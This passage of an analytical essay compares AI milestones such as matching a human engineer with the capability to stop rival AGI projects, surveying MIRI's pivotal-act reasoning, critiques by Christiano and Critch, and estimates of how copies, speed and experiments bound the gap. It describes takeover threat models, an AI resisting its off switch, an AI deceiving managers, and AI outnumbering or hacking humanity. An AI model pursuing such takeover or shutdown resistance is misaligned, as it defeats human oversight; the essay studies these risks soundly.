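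The survey by Grace and colleagues explicitly includes cost in its definition of high-level machine intelligence, while most of the other definitions do not. If an AI did the battery engineer's job perfectly for ten times the salary, Bensinger could call it a match for a human scientist, but it would not meet the survey's definition. The company would probably keep the engineer, but a government in a hurry to build a weapon might pay ten times as much. A milestone that includes cost can therefore come too late to serve as a security warning.

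### Clean and messy work in late 2026

In clean domains, AI has gone well past the level of an ordinary expert. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the AI, but not whether the proof is correct. In 2023 Ngo had expected the best humans to still be ahead of AI at producing new theorems at the end of 2025, less than a year before OpenAI published the solution.

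Progress on other checkable work has also been rapid. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Biology combines clean and messy work. Searching a DNA database for unfamiliar enzymes is fairly clean, because the data already exist and many copies of an AI can divide them up. Working out what an enzyme does usually takes laboratory experiments, and extra copies of an AI can't make cells grow faster. If people choose the question and the AI only does the searching, even an important discovery is weak evidence that AI can choose a promising question itself.

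AI also has trouble with work that depends on judgement. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements, which included more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tests may have been useless because a good test has to measure something its users didn't know they needed to measure, and software can't easily check whether it does. AI research runs mostly on computers, but an AI working on batteries would have to wait for the results of physical experiments, and a faulty sensor might mislead it in a way that has no close equivalent in software.

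Everyday professional work is also harder for AI than its mathematical results might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from models' general capability scores, which may account for part of the gap. But a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it fits with METR's finding that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

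If AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck may move to later stages such as testing and checking. A battery engineer with an AI assistant might have fifty plausible explanations in a morning but only enough equipment to test three.

On the evidence so far, AI has not matched a good human scientist across all the work of a messy field. Bensinger excluded GPT-4 because it could do hardly any new scientific work. That reason is much weaker for the best systems now, because AI exceeds nearly all people at mathematics, which many sciences rely on. The remaining shortfall seems to be mostly in physical work, judging what is worth doing, and learning a particular setting over a long period. It could shrink quickly, since METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, although they started from very different levels.

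### What human-level milestones are good for

These milestones have the great advantage of being testable. A company could give an AI and several engineers the same faulty production line and compare the results after a year. This would be slow and expensive, but much safer than testing for a decisive strategic advantage, which could involve starting a war or shutting down a competitor.

Tests have to resemble the work in question. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, warns against proxies that are easy to grade. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory and reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs. The essay recommends real tasks with economic value, and treats new theorems, scientific discoveries and engineering designs as three separate milestones. Separating them looks wise now that AI has progressed much further with theorems than with the other two.

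Real tasks are hard to use as a measure of AI capability. Once AI can do some of the jobs on a freelancing website, clients will stop advertising them, so the share of advertised jobs that AI can do may stay close to zero however good it gets. Long tasks are also slow to calibrate, because a person has to spend a month on a month-long task to show how long it takes. Even a good result can be hard to interpret. In January 2026 METR noted that all the tasks in one of its test suites were self-contained, while most human tasks that last for months require collaboration. It would be unclear whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with no help at all.

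Human-level milestones also track economic effects better than most alternatives. If an AI can do a job as well as a person for less money, employers have a reason to use it, and wages and hiring may change soon afterwards. The link is loose, though, because companies can take years to adopt something that already works, and Grace and colleagues told their respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Test results may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why, if AI can do hour-long tasks about half the time, people still spend so much time writing emails that take minutes. Part of the answer may be that the writer knows things about the recipient that the AI doesn't. Economists would still learn a lot if AI matched engineers in a messy field, because much skilled work has the same features.

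### Why matching an engineer gives no power over rivals

The world already has many thousands of people who can do what these milestones require. Bensinger accepts that at least some humans are STEM-level by his definition. No such person can prevent a foreign laboratory from deploying AGI, and neither can the companies that employ hundreds of them. An AI that matched one engineer would give its developer the equivalent of one more engineer. Bensinger himself thinks the weakest STEM-level AGIs could not stop other AGIs from destroying the world.

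An AI engineer differs from a human one because its owner can copy it and perhaps run it much faster. A laboratory with a million copies might develop technologies that no human team could produce in time. But its power over rivals would depend on how many copies it could run, what equipment they had and what its competitors were doing. A test of one copy against one engineer measures none of these. The Navier–Stokes proof surpassed what any mathematician had managed, but it did not allow OpenAI to stop Google or Anthropic from training their next models.

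An AI can also bring its owner closer to a decisive strategic advantage without reaching human-level capability. An AI that was hopeless at fixing batteries might be extraordinarily good at breaking into computers and disabling data centres. It would fail Bensinger's test and most of the others, but its owner might still be closer to stopping rivals than the owner of a perfect artificial engineer.

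## The argument that preventing rival AGI is the threshold that matters

The case for preferring the prevention threshold to a human-level one comes largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Bensinger worked on his estimate of nanotechnology. Its researchers concluded that for the arrival of AGI to go well, someone would have to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it, and that this would probably take an AI much more useful than one extra engineer.

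### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

MIRI (2017) explained its "strategic background" in an appeal for donations. Its staff worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, asking how it would most likely come about and then asking the same of each earlier step, until they reached something that people could do at the time.

MIRI wanted a good long-run future for all sentient beings. It thought nobody could yet say much about what that future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in their own idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to improve its judgement and fully solve the alignment problem. This period could not begin while any group that learned to build AGI might cause a global catastrophe soon afterwards. Someone would first have to end this dangerous time, which MIRI called the acute risk period.

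MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require some new technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other technology that could end it. A project with an early AGI could use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the period. MIRI called such a system "minimal aligned AGI".

The remaining steps concern the builders of AGI, who would need a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, as well as tight security and trustworthy leaders. They would also need to understand which parts of their system were working on which problems, and how. MIRI doubted that anyone could make most kinds of AGI safe without years of delay once they were built, so leading researchers would have to choose understandable designs early. It believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

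Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan to build AGI. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI was working only on the last step, the choice of designs. A footnote to the original list mentions other routes to a good outcome, which MIRI thought less likely but still worth some of the world's effort.

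That footnote matters because a chain of steps can be the most likely single route and still be unlikely. If MIRI had been 70% confident in each of six independent steps, the whole chain would have had about a 12% chance of being right. The other routes together might have been much more probable.

### Minimal capability, maximal care

The "minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" refers to capability. MIRI holds that a developer should make alignment the top priority and give the system no more ability than it needs to end the acute risk period. Each additional ability must also be aligned and gives the project another way to fail. At least two readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as they could and then deploy at once.

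Keeping a system weak is not a substitute for making it safe. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its developers intended. A commenter asked about a developer who couldn't solve some safety problem and instead kept the system too small for the problem to appear. The reply was that a developer who had to rely heavily on this would probably be "in a really bad state".

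MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a similar rule in *Minimality principle* two months before the appeal. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs following it from destroying the world six months later. He judged a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look. If a company wants more batteries, an AI that searches only among chemical compounds is fairly safe, but one that considers every possible way of getting more batteries might think of deceiving the company's managers. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers make such broad searches rare and visible, and check the results before the AI continues.

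MIRI was interested in such limited systems by early 2016. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users give it, unlike a "Sovereign", which makes its own long-term plans. Yudkowsky's example is an AGI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the future with pink cars.

Even a modest task can be hard to limit. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, uses the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom is a program that maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it has a reason to fetch more water, in case there is a leak, and to stop Mickey from switching it off. Soares said that researchers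 had not found a way to combine a goal with an off switch so that the system keeps the switch working but neither resists its use nor tries to get someone to press it.

### How this differs from matching an engineer

MIRI's 2017 list does not compare its threshold with a human engineer's abilities. Eight months earlier, Soares had used a milestone closer to human level, saying that people would probably be able to build "something like an automated scientist" in our lifetimes.

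An early form of the contrast appears on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about alignment. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* separates abilities that matter once they reach a fixed level, regardless of human ability, from abilities that matter because they exceed ours. Thinking of strategies that no person would think of is an ability of the second kind. The first kind includes enough engineering skill to develop infrastructure that quickly copies itself, or any other skill that quickly brings "a decisive real-world technological advantage", even if the AI is poor at everything else.

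If that is right, the important level of engineering skill would match a good human engineer's only by coincidence. The important level is not strictly fixed, however, because it still depends on what rivals can do.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses a deck of cards to explain why most milestones matter less than they seem to. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and someone keeps dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the deal. A voice assistant is an ordinary card, so the dealing continues after companies build one. This answers an argument people sometimes make, that companies will build voice assistants because customers want them and so won't build general AI. An AI that matched a battery engineer would also be an ordinary card, unless it changed what others could build afterwards. The page lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis,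 a famous problem about prime numbers, as valuable events that would leave the danger unchanged.

Arbital defines a "pivotal act" as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Most people now use the term more narrowly, for an action that lastingly prevents other AGI systems from destroying the world. Under the broader definition, a pivotal act need not stop anyone else from building AGI. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI helps to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might then solve the alignment problem while everyone else was still racing to build AGI.

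### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these texts support the following argument:

1. Once one group can build AGI, many others soon can.
2. At least one of them will deploy a system that causes a catastrophe.
3. One careful project therefore does not end the danger, and someone has to stop the others.
4. Nothing short of AGI will stop them in time.
5. AGI above some level of capability could stop them.

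If all of this is true, the first system above that level is the one developers must align. An AI below it might cure diseases or put people out of work, but it could not end the danger.

The argument also implies little time to correct mistakes. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger gave humanity little chance of surviving the first five years after someone invents STEM-level AGI, and thought humanity could end within a year or even three months. With decades, people could try several approaches, fail at some and build political support for the rest.

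### A target and a warning

A careful developer can treat the ability to prevent rival AGI as a target, because an aligned AI with that ability could end the acute risk period. The same threshold can serve as a warning to everyone else, since a misaligned AI or a hostile group that reached it could win.

Both uses involve roughly the same capability. To stop every other AGI project, an AI has to overcome any resistance from companies and governments, and keep doing so. An AI that could do this for its operators could also do it for itself. A misaligned AI would probably have a motive as well. Bensinger, following Bostrom, argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no one able to interfere. Another AGI with different goals might interfere more effectively than anyone else, so a misaligned AI would have much the same reason as a careful developer to stop rival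 systems.

The match is not exact, because the careful developer has a harder job. It has to avoid killing people, limit the damage and leave humanity free to decide what happens next, all of which a misaligned AI could ignore. Soares made a related point about a hypothetical box that, given any mathematical function, finds the input that maximizes it. He said he would know how to use the box to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good with it.

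An AI probably becomes dangerous at a somewhat lower level of capability than it would need to help prevent rival AGI, so the argument's conclusion is too simple. Developers would have to align every system above the lower level, including some too weak to help against rivals, and the deadline for alignment research would come earlier than if only the higher level mattered.

### Whether many groups could soon build AGI

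In 2017 MIRI did not know whether AGI would come from a small startup or a large multinational collaboration. If a startup could build it, hundreds of other groups might follow within a year or two, but only a few companies and governments could build it if it took an enormous number of specialised chips. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments that controlled those firms could greatly influence who builds AGI.

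This objection looks stronger now than in 2017, because the leading models depend on very large data centres. But controlling chips would probably slow the spread of AGI without stopping it. A finished model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them could run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Better training methods also tend to reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability.

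The argument also applies if only a few groups can build AGI. If three companies and two governments can build it, and nobody can make all five careful, the danger remains. Having fewer groups mainly affects how hard it would be for the leader to stop the others. How long the leader would have before they caught up is a separate question.

### Whether one of them would cause a catastrophe

The number of groups matters because small risks add up. If each of $n$ groups independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them does is

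$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each group carries a 2% risk, the total risk is about 10% with five groups and about 87% with a hundred. Bensinger similarly argues that if AGI is widely available, someone will eventually run a powerful system without safety measures. He worries about the least informed and least cautious people who could get one, so the typical developer's caution is little reassurance.

The risks from different groups may not be independent, however. If alignment turned out to be easy and everyone used the same reliable method, the risk from every group would fall at once. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, thought that developers would increasingly want some parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better, but did not claim that this would be enough for safety.

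Commercial pressure probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Customers complain when a coding agent deletes a failing test, so its developer has a good reason to fix that. But they would have nothing to complain about if an AI behaved perfectly until it was able to take over. Alignment in the usual sense also doesn't protect anyone from bad users, since an AI that faithfully did what a terrorist group intended would be aligned with the group.

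A better objection is that a careless group's AGI might do only limited damage if well-behaved AI systems had already secured the world's computers and prepared people for new diseases. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. A sceptical commenter asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. A plan to prevent rival AGI raises the same questions, so a defence this strong may itself be a form of prevention. More secure software alone would avoid some of these problems, but it would also stop fewer attacks.

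How well defences work depends partly on how evenly matched the two sides are. Arbital compares a very advanced AI to a superhuman Go player that gives the best human a two-stone head start and still wins. Such an AI might beat people who had far more money and weapons. But if the defenders had AI of similar ability, their extra resources should help them a lot. The claim that one bad system is enough for a catastrophe is therefore much weaker in a slow takeoff, with several developers close together, than in a fast one.

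### Whether someone has to stop the others

Even if one careful project can't end the danger by itself, stopping the others may not be necessary. The project might give its rivals a reliable alignment method, as Arbital's fifty fast researchers could. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano rejected the search for a single pivotal act and argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without any one contribution having to be decisive. In his view, they could speed up alignment research, show people convincingly what misaligned AI might do, and take the opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow.

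A commenter on Raemon's post made a similar argument using nuclear power plants. Engineers usually make a plant safe by adding layers of defence throughout the system, so that a failure in one part does not spread, rather than by relying on one strong intervention. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of such acts in the past is weak evidence. A general rule about complex systems gives no warning of its exceptions. This seems right, but it doesn't show that AGI is an exception. The power plant comparison works if a misaligned AI's failures stay small enough for other defences to catch them, but not if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

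Raemon added that many plans sound helpful but would not get the world out of the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them. It is fair to ask whether the contributions in Christiano's alternative would together achieve this, and to ask the same of supposed pivotal acts. Raemon complained that people were applying the term "pivotal act" to anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. Someone replied that a six-year delay could count, but only if a second plan turned those years into lasting success.

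The argument still holds if several companies and governments reach the prevention threshold together, through a series of actions. Christiano's view is a bigger challenge when it implies that AGI could become safe while many groups continued to deploy it. The threshold would then no longer be useful as a target, though it would still mark the point at which a misaligned AI could win.

Critch objects mainly to the effects of an institution planning such an act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that the side effects of being willing to carry out a pivotal act might outweigh its benefits, or even prevent it from happening. This could make a race worse. If a company discovered that a competitor intended to use AGI to shut it down, it would have a strong reason to build AGI first and hide its progress. The careful project would then have less time for safety, which is why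 it needed a lead.

Critch still thinks humanity should make a large change of course, but he objects to getting the whole change from one act by one agent. He prefers a process that involves many people and institutions. His objection would still matter if all five premises were true, because it concerns the effects of pursuing the threshold, not where it lies. A defender of the pivotal act could reasonably answer that a shared process might take too long, but a plan that makes every rival hurry also leaves less time.

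### Whether any act is both safe and sufficient

Few people who take superintelligence seriously doubt that a powerful enough system could stop rival projects. It is much less clear that a developer could build one that is both strong enough to do this and safe. Arbital treats this as the central problem for limited AI. Making something perfectly safe is trivial if it doesn't have to perform a pivotal act, and Arbital gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

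Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that nobody had found an act weak enough for an AI to do safely but strong enough to stop other AGI from destroying the world, and that no such act exists. An argument by Bensinger may explain why. He guesses that halting the spread of AGI indefinitely would take an AI about capable enough to develop nanotechnology. Nobody could train it on many examples of that task, so its abilities would have to extend far beyond its training. It would also have to direct its thinking very efficiently towards the goal, and Bensinger expects it will be hard to keep an AI that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the outside world.

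This claim is consistent with the fifth premise, since AGI could still stop the other projects. But it removes most of the premise's practical value, because a developer would know what level of AI to aim for but have no safe way to use it.

The claim is hard to assess because nobody can list every possible act, and people may have ideas they prefer not to publish. Bensinger said some of MIRI's strategic thinking was "reasonably sensitive" and that its staff had repeatedly failed to word it in a way they were comfortable publishing. Another reason for doubt is that AI abilities have developed unevenly. An AI might be brilliant at one part of engineering and know almost nothing about human psychology, which would make it worse at manipulating its operators. Arbital discusses AI with this restriction but notes that most interesting tasks turn out to need general abilities. If that holds for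 the tasks that matter here, uneven development won't help much.

Some researchers doubt that an AI is easier to align if its task is limited. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered the task of putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. She argued that "undesirable side effects" is very complex to define, because people object to so many different things, while a given agent's goals might have a fairly short mathematical description. She therefore thought it might be easier to build an AI that worked out what humanity would want on reflection, and pursued that.

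Yudkowsky replied that this would be much harder. Developers would have to learn what people want in situations unlike any in their data, and the people rating the AI's answers could be fooled. He thought training an AI to accept correction would be easier, though still not easy. If Kosoy is right, "minimal" is less useful advice than MIRI believed, because limiting the system's task might save little alignment work.

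### Whether governments could stop AGI without AGI

The premise that nothing short of AGI will stop rival projects is partly a judgement about politics. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky said that a few cooperating projects could not prevent someone else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He thought a few major governments could not prevent it either if they "aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things". This leaves open what governments could do if they accepted much greater risks. Bensinger's 2023 argument has a similar gap, because he expected disaster unless there was a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, though he thought it very likely that neither would come in time.

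MIRI now works mainly on achieving that coordination. By 2022, according to Bensinger's comments on the *Six Dimensions* document, Yudkowsky and Soares had decided that MIRI's alignment research was progressing too slowly for the time they thought was left. In 2024, MIRI prioritized policy and communications over technical research. It said its new objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

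MIRI's 2024 strategy keeps much of the 2017 reasoning. Its leading hope was that countries would together prevent powerful AGI long enough to develop a way of making people more intelligent, and that these people would then solve alignment. The world still has to leave the acute risk period and gain time to think, but an agreement between governments replaces the minimal aligned AGI. Enhancing human intelligence was also on Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts.

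*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence. Its example is Go, where programs took about a year to advance from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI passed through the useful range that fast, a developer would have very little time to recognise a system that was just strong enough and hold it at that level, so a minimal system may never have been a realistic place to stop. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AI may improve more slowly at messy engineering.

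In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The draft relies on the concentrated chip supply, which makes it harder for many groups to build AGI. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

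MIRI now campaigns for a treaty, which it would have no reason to do if it were certain that only AGI could stop other AGI. Its change of strategy doesn't prove that governments can stop AGI without building it, though. No such treaty is in force, and MIRI seems to have changed course mainly because it lost confidence that anyone could align a powerful enough system in time. It now seems to think a treaty is unlikely but still a better bet than building the AI. The critical essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* reviews MIRI's early plans and suggests that pausing or slowing AI may have been the right aim twelve years earlier as well.

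If a halt succeeds, no one builds an AI strong enough to stop all the others, so no one has to align one during the halt. The threshold then serves only as a warning. Governments have to act well before any system reaches it, because a misaligned AI might be dangerous at a lower level. To enforce the halt, they would also need something easier to measure, such as the number of chips a project has.

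## How far human-level science is from the power to stop rivals

Bensinger thinks the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform a pivotal act. But he expects one to become possible within a few years of their invention, because developers would quickly go on to build far more powerful systems.

He thinks human scientists could eventually develop the technology for a pivotal act, perhaps a form of nanotechnology, without AGI, but he guesses that misaligned AGI will destroy humanity before they finish. On this view, human-level science is mostly years of work away from the power to stop rivals, and AI could close the gap by doing that work faster.

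In a footnote to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger writes that planning on a pivotal act that left the rest of the world alone for five years after the invention of STEM-level AGI would border on suicidal. He considers even one year a large risk and three years clearly too long.

### What a short gap assumes

The gap can be this short only if developers keep building stronger systems and AI does not stall near the human level. Bensinger expects developers to keep going unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. AI must also be able to devise some decisive technology, and someone must build and test it in the time available.

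Bensinger thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall at human level, because AI would have to land in the narrow range of human ability and stay there. *The Problem* adds that humans are far from the best possible scientists. They are bad at mental arithmetic, and the width of the birth canal has limited the size of their brains. By contrast, developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

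Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he says, and for most tasks they have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, for example, but has few step-by-step records of successful negotiations. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might therefore keep getting better at tests without becoming much better at anything outside.

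Reed's argument is a good objection to a leap from automated AI research to superintelligence, but it is weaker against Bensinger, who starts from a more capable AI. An AI that could do all the work of a messy science, including the experiments, would already have found some way to learn from the real world. The argument may mostly be a reason to expect STEM-level AGI to arrive later.

### Better thinking, faster thinking and many copies

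Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, summarises three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom described, each of which suggests a way AI could get from human-level science to the power to stop rivals. One thinks much better than people, another thinks faster, and the third consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group.

The value of better thinking is the hardest to estimate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, won a game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the game to show that a more capable mind can be worth more than a vast number of less capable ones. They also note that exceptional researchers in some fields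 can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human brains and educations differ only modestly.

Better thinking has limits. Weather forecasts get less reliable further into the future because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere and small errors grow. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Sotala also reviews research on which professions develop genuine expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters do, but stockbrokers and clinical psychologists develop much less of it, apparently because their work gives them poor feedback. Even a very capable AI could get poor feedback in a science with slow experiments.

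Faster thinking helps most when each step depends on the one before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, it could do 40 years of thinking in under ten months.

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument about copies in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI with merely human abilities could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Karnofsky drew on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that training would take $10^{30}$ operations and that each copy would need $10^{14}$ operations per second:

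$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

Karnofsky assumed that an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Its developer could run about 300 million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

Newer figures give a similar total. Amodei expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of a model trained on them. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people. Training runs of the size Karnofsky imagined may also come sooner than he assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that GPT-4's training, which reportedly ended in 2022, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. They also cite an estimate that the largest runs have been growing about 4.5-fold a year. If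 that trend continued, a run of $10^{30}$ operations would be possible around 2030.

A hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries less than a hundred times as fast, because some of them would duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a speedup of about 30-fold. On that assumption, a team that thinks 100 times faster is better than a team 100 times larger, at least when thinking is all that matters. But the number of AI copies would also keep growing. If trends continued, AI's total research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year after it matched that of humans, because lower running costs would increase it 10-fold and more computing hardware would increase it another 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, it would grow 5-fold a year.

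Developers could combine these routes. Bensinger thinks a thousand scanned copies of top researchers' brains, running at a thousand times human speed, could easily halt AI progress for as long as they wanted. Together they would do a million researcher-years of thinking each year, though they would be no smarter than the best scientists alive.

### The 2017 nanotechnology estimate

The 2017 draft on decisive nanotechnology by Bensinger and a MIRI colleague gives some idea of how much work might separate human-level science from the power to stop rivals. They first imagined fifty copies of John von Neumann, divided into five teams, with many laboratory technicians and other support staff. They then considered a more realistic project led by someone, such as Elon Musk, who could attract top researchers. They assumed no advances in AI.

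| Project | Time allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty von Neumanns in five teams | 25 years | 50% |
| $10 billion budget | 10 years | 15% |
| $10 billion budget | 25 years | 40% |
| $20 billion budget | 50 years | 85% |

The authors called these predictions rough and intuitive and said they had not used a formal model. More time or money would not have raised their confidence much above 85%, partly because some experts think this kind of nanotechnology is much harder. The authors would have been very surprised if ten von Neumanns working together needed more than 500 years.

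Guesses like these are weak evidence about nanotechnology, but they show what a short gap would require. If the whole 25 years consisted of thinking, the five teams could finish in about nine days at a thousand times human speed. But the teams include technicians because some of the work is physical. The draft lists three obstacles: fitting the pieces together, doing some difficult computations, and making basic tools for making better ones. AI could probably speed up the first two enormously, but making tools means working with real materials. The draft does not estimate how much of the 25 years would be physical work.

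Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends more estimates of this general kind. Forecasters would choose a specific technology, state the AI's capabilities and resources, and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop. That would improve on the 2017 draft, which assumed that AI would not advance.

### When some of the work can't be hurried

Suppose a 25-year programme would succeed, and a fraction $e$ of that time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up. If AI does the rest $s$ times as fast, the programme takes

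$$T = 25\left(e + \frac{1-e}{s}\right) \text{ years}$$

If experiments take up half of the 25-year programme, even unlimited thinking speed leaves 12.5 years, and if they take up a tenth, it leaves 2.5 years. Thinking 100 times faster than people brings the totals down to about 12.6 and 2.7 years. Any further increase in speed saves less than three months, so the length of the gap then depends almost entirely on how long the experiments take.

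A project with Bensinger's deadline could perhaps survive a gap of 2.5 years, which he would consider very risky, but a gap of 12.5 years would be hopeless. The second project would have to shorten the experiments more than 12-fold to finish them within a year.

People who expect a short gap accept that speeding up one part of research doesn't shorten the rest. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, most of it spent in the shop. But the page argues that a more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment and would run faster, more informative experiments in parallel. If so, the time human scientists spend on experiments is a poor guide to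 the time AI would need.

How much extra thinking would speed up research depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula that assumes it always can to some extent. With a thousand times as much thinking and no extra equipment or physical labour, the formula implies that research would initially go about 38 times as fast. If half the work were experiments that nobody could shorten, research could never go more than twice as fast. The formula gives thinking a weight of 70% because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, which is weak evidence about nanotechnology in particular.

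### Soares's case for thought

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares's 2021 response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that deep, high-quality thinking is very likely what an AI still needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Living cells already contain general-purpose machinery for building molecules, so an AI that understood proteins well enough might not need to invent a factory. It could get money and hire people over the internet to do physical tasks. Soares also thinks physics has repeatedly turned out to allow powerful shortcuts, such as nuclear fission.

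Soares expects the power to stop rivals to arrive suddenly. He argues that an AI that had done 90% of the reasoning for a nanomachine would not have a machine with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith was not so sure, because many technologies improve gradually. The first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvements before one could cross the Atlantic. Soares replied that a nearly complete design would let its owner do many impressive things, but not "90%-save the world".

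Soares seems right about prevention, since stopping nine rivals out of ten still leaves one. But a project's impressive intermediate results could also warn everyone else, so whether the gap closed without warning would depend partly on how well the project kept them secret.

Carlsmith also noticed that the argument relies on few technologies. He found it harder to imagine an AI gaining a decisive advantage through persuasion, economic productivity or control of conventional weapons, especially without unlimited hacking ability. Soares thought that nanotechnology, biotechnology, unlimited hacking and a few more speculative possibilities were easily enough for such an advantage. If hacking alone were enough, slow experiments would barely matter, because hacking needs hardly any laboratory work.

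### The case for experiment

Critics of the argument have concentrated on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that a hostile AI might design "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated the idea in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase, but scientists had tried to build diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that began in the early 2000s, hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

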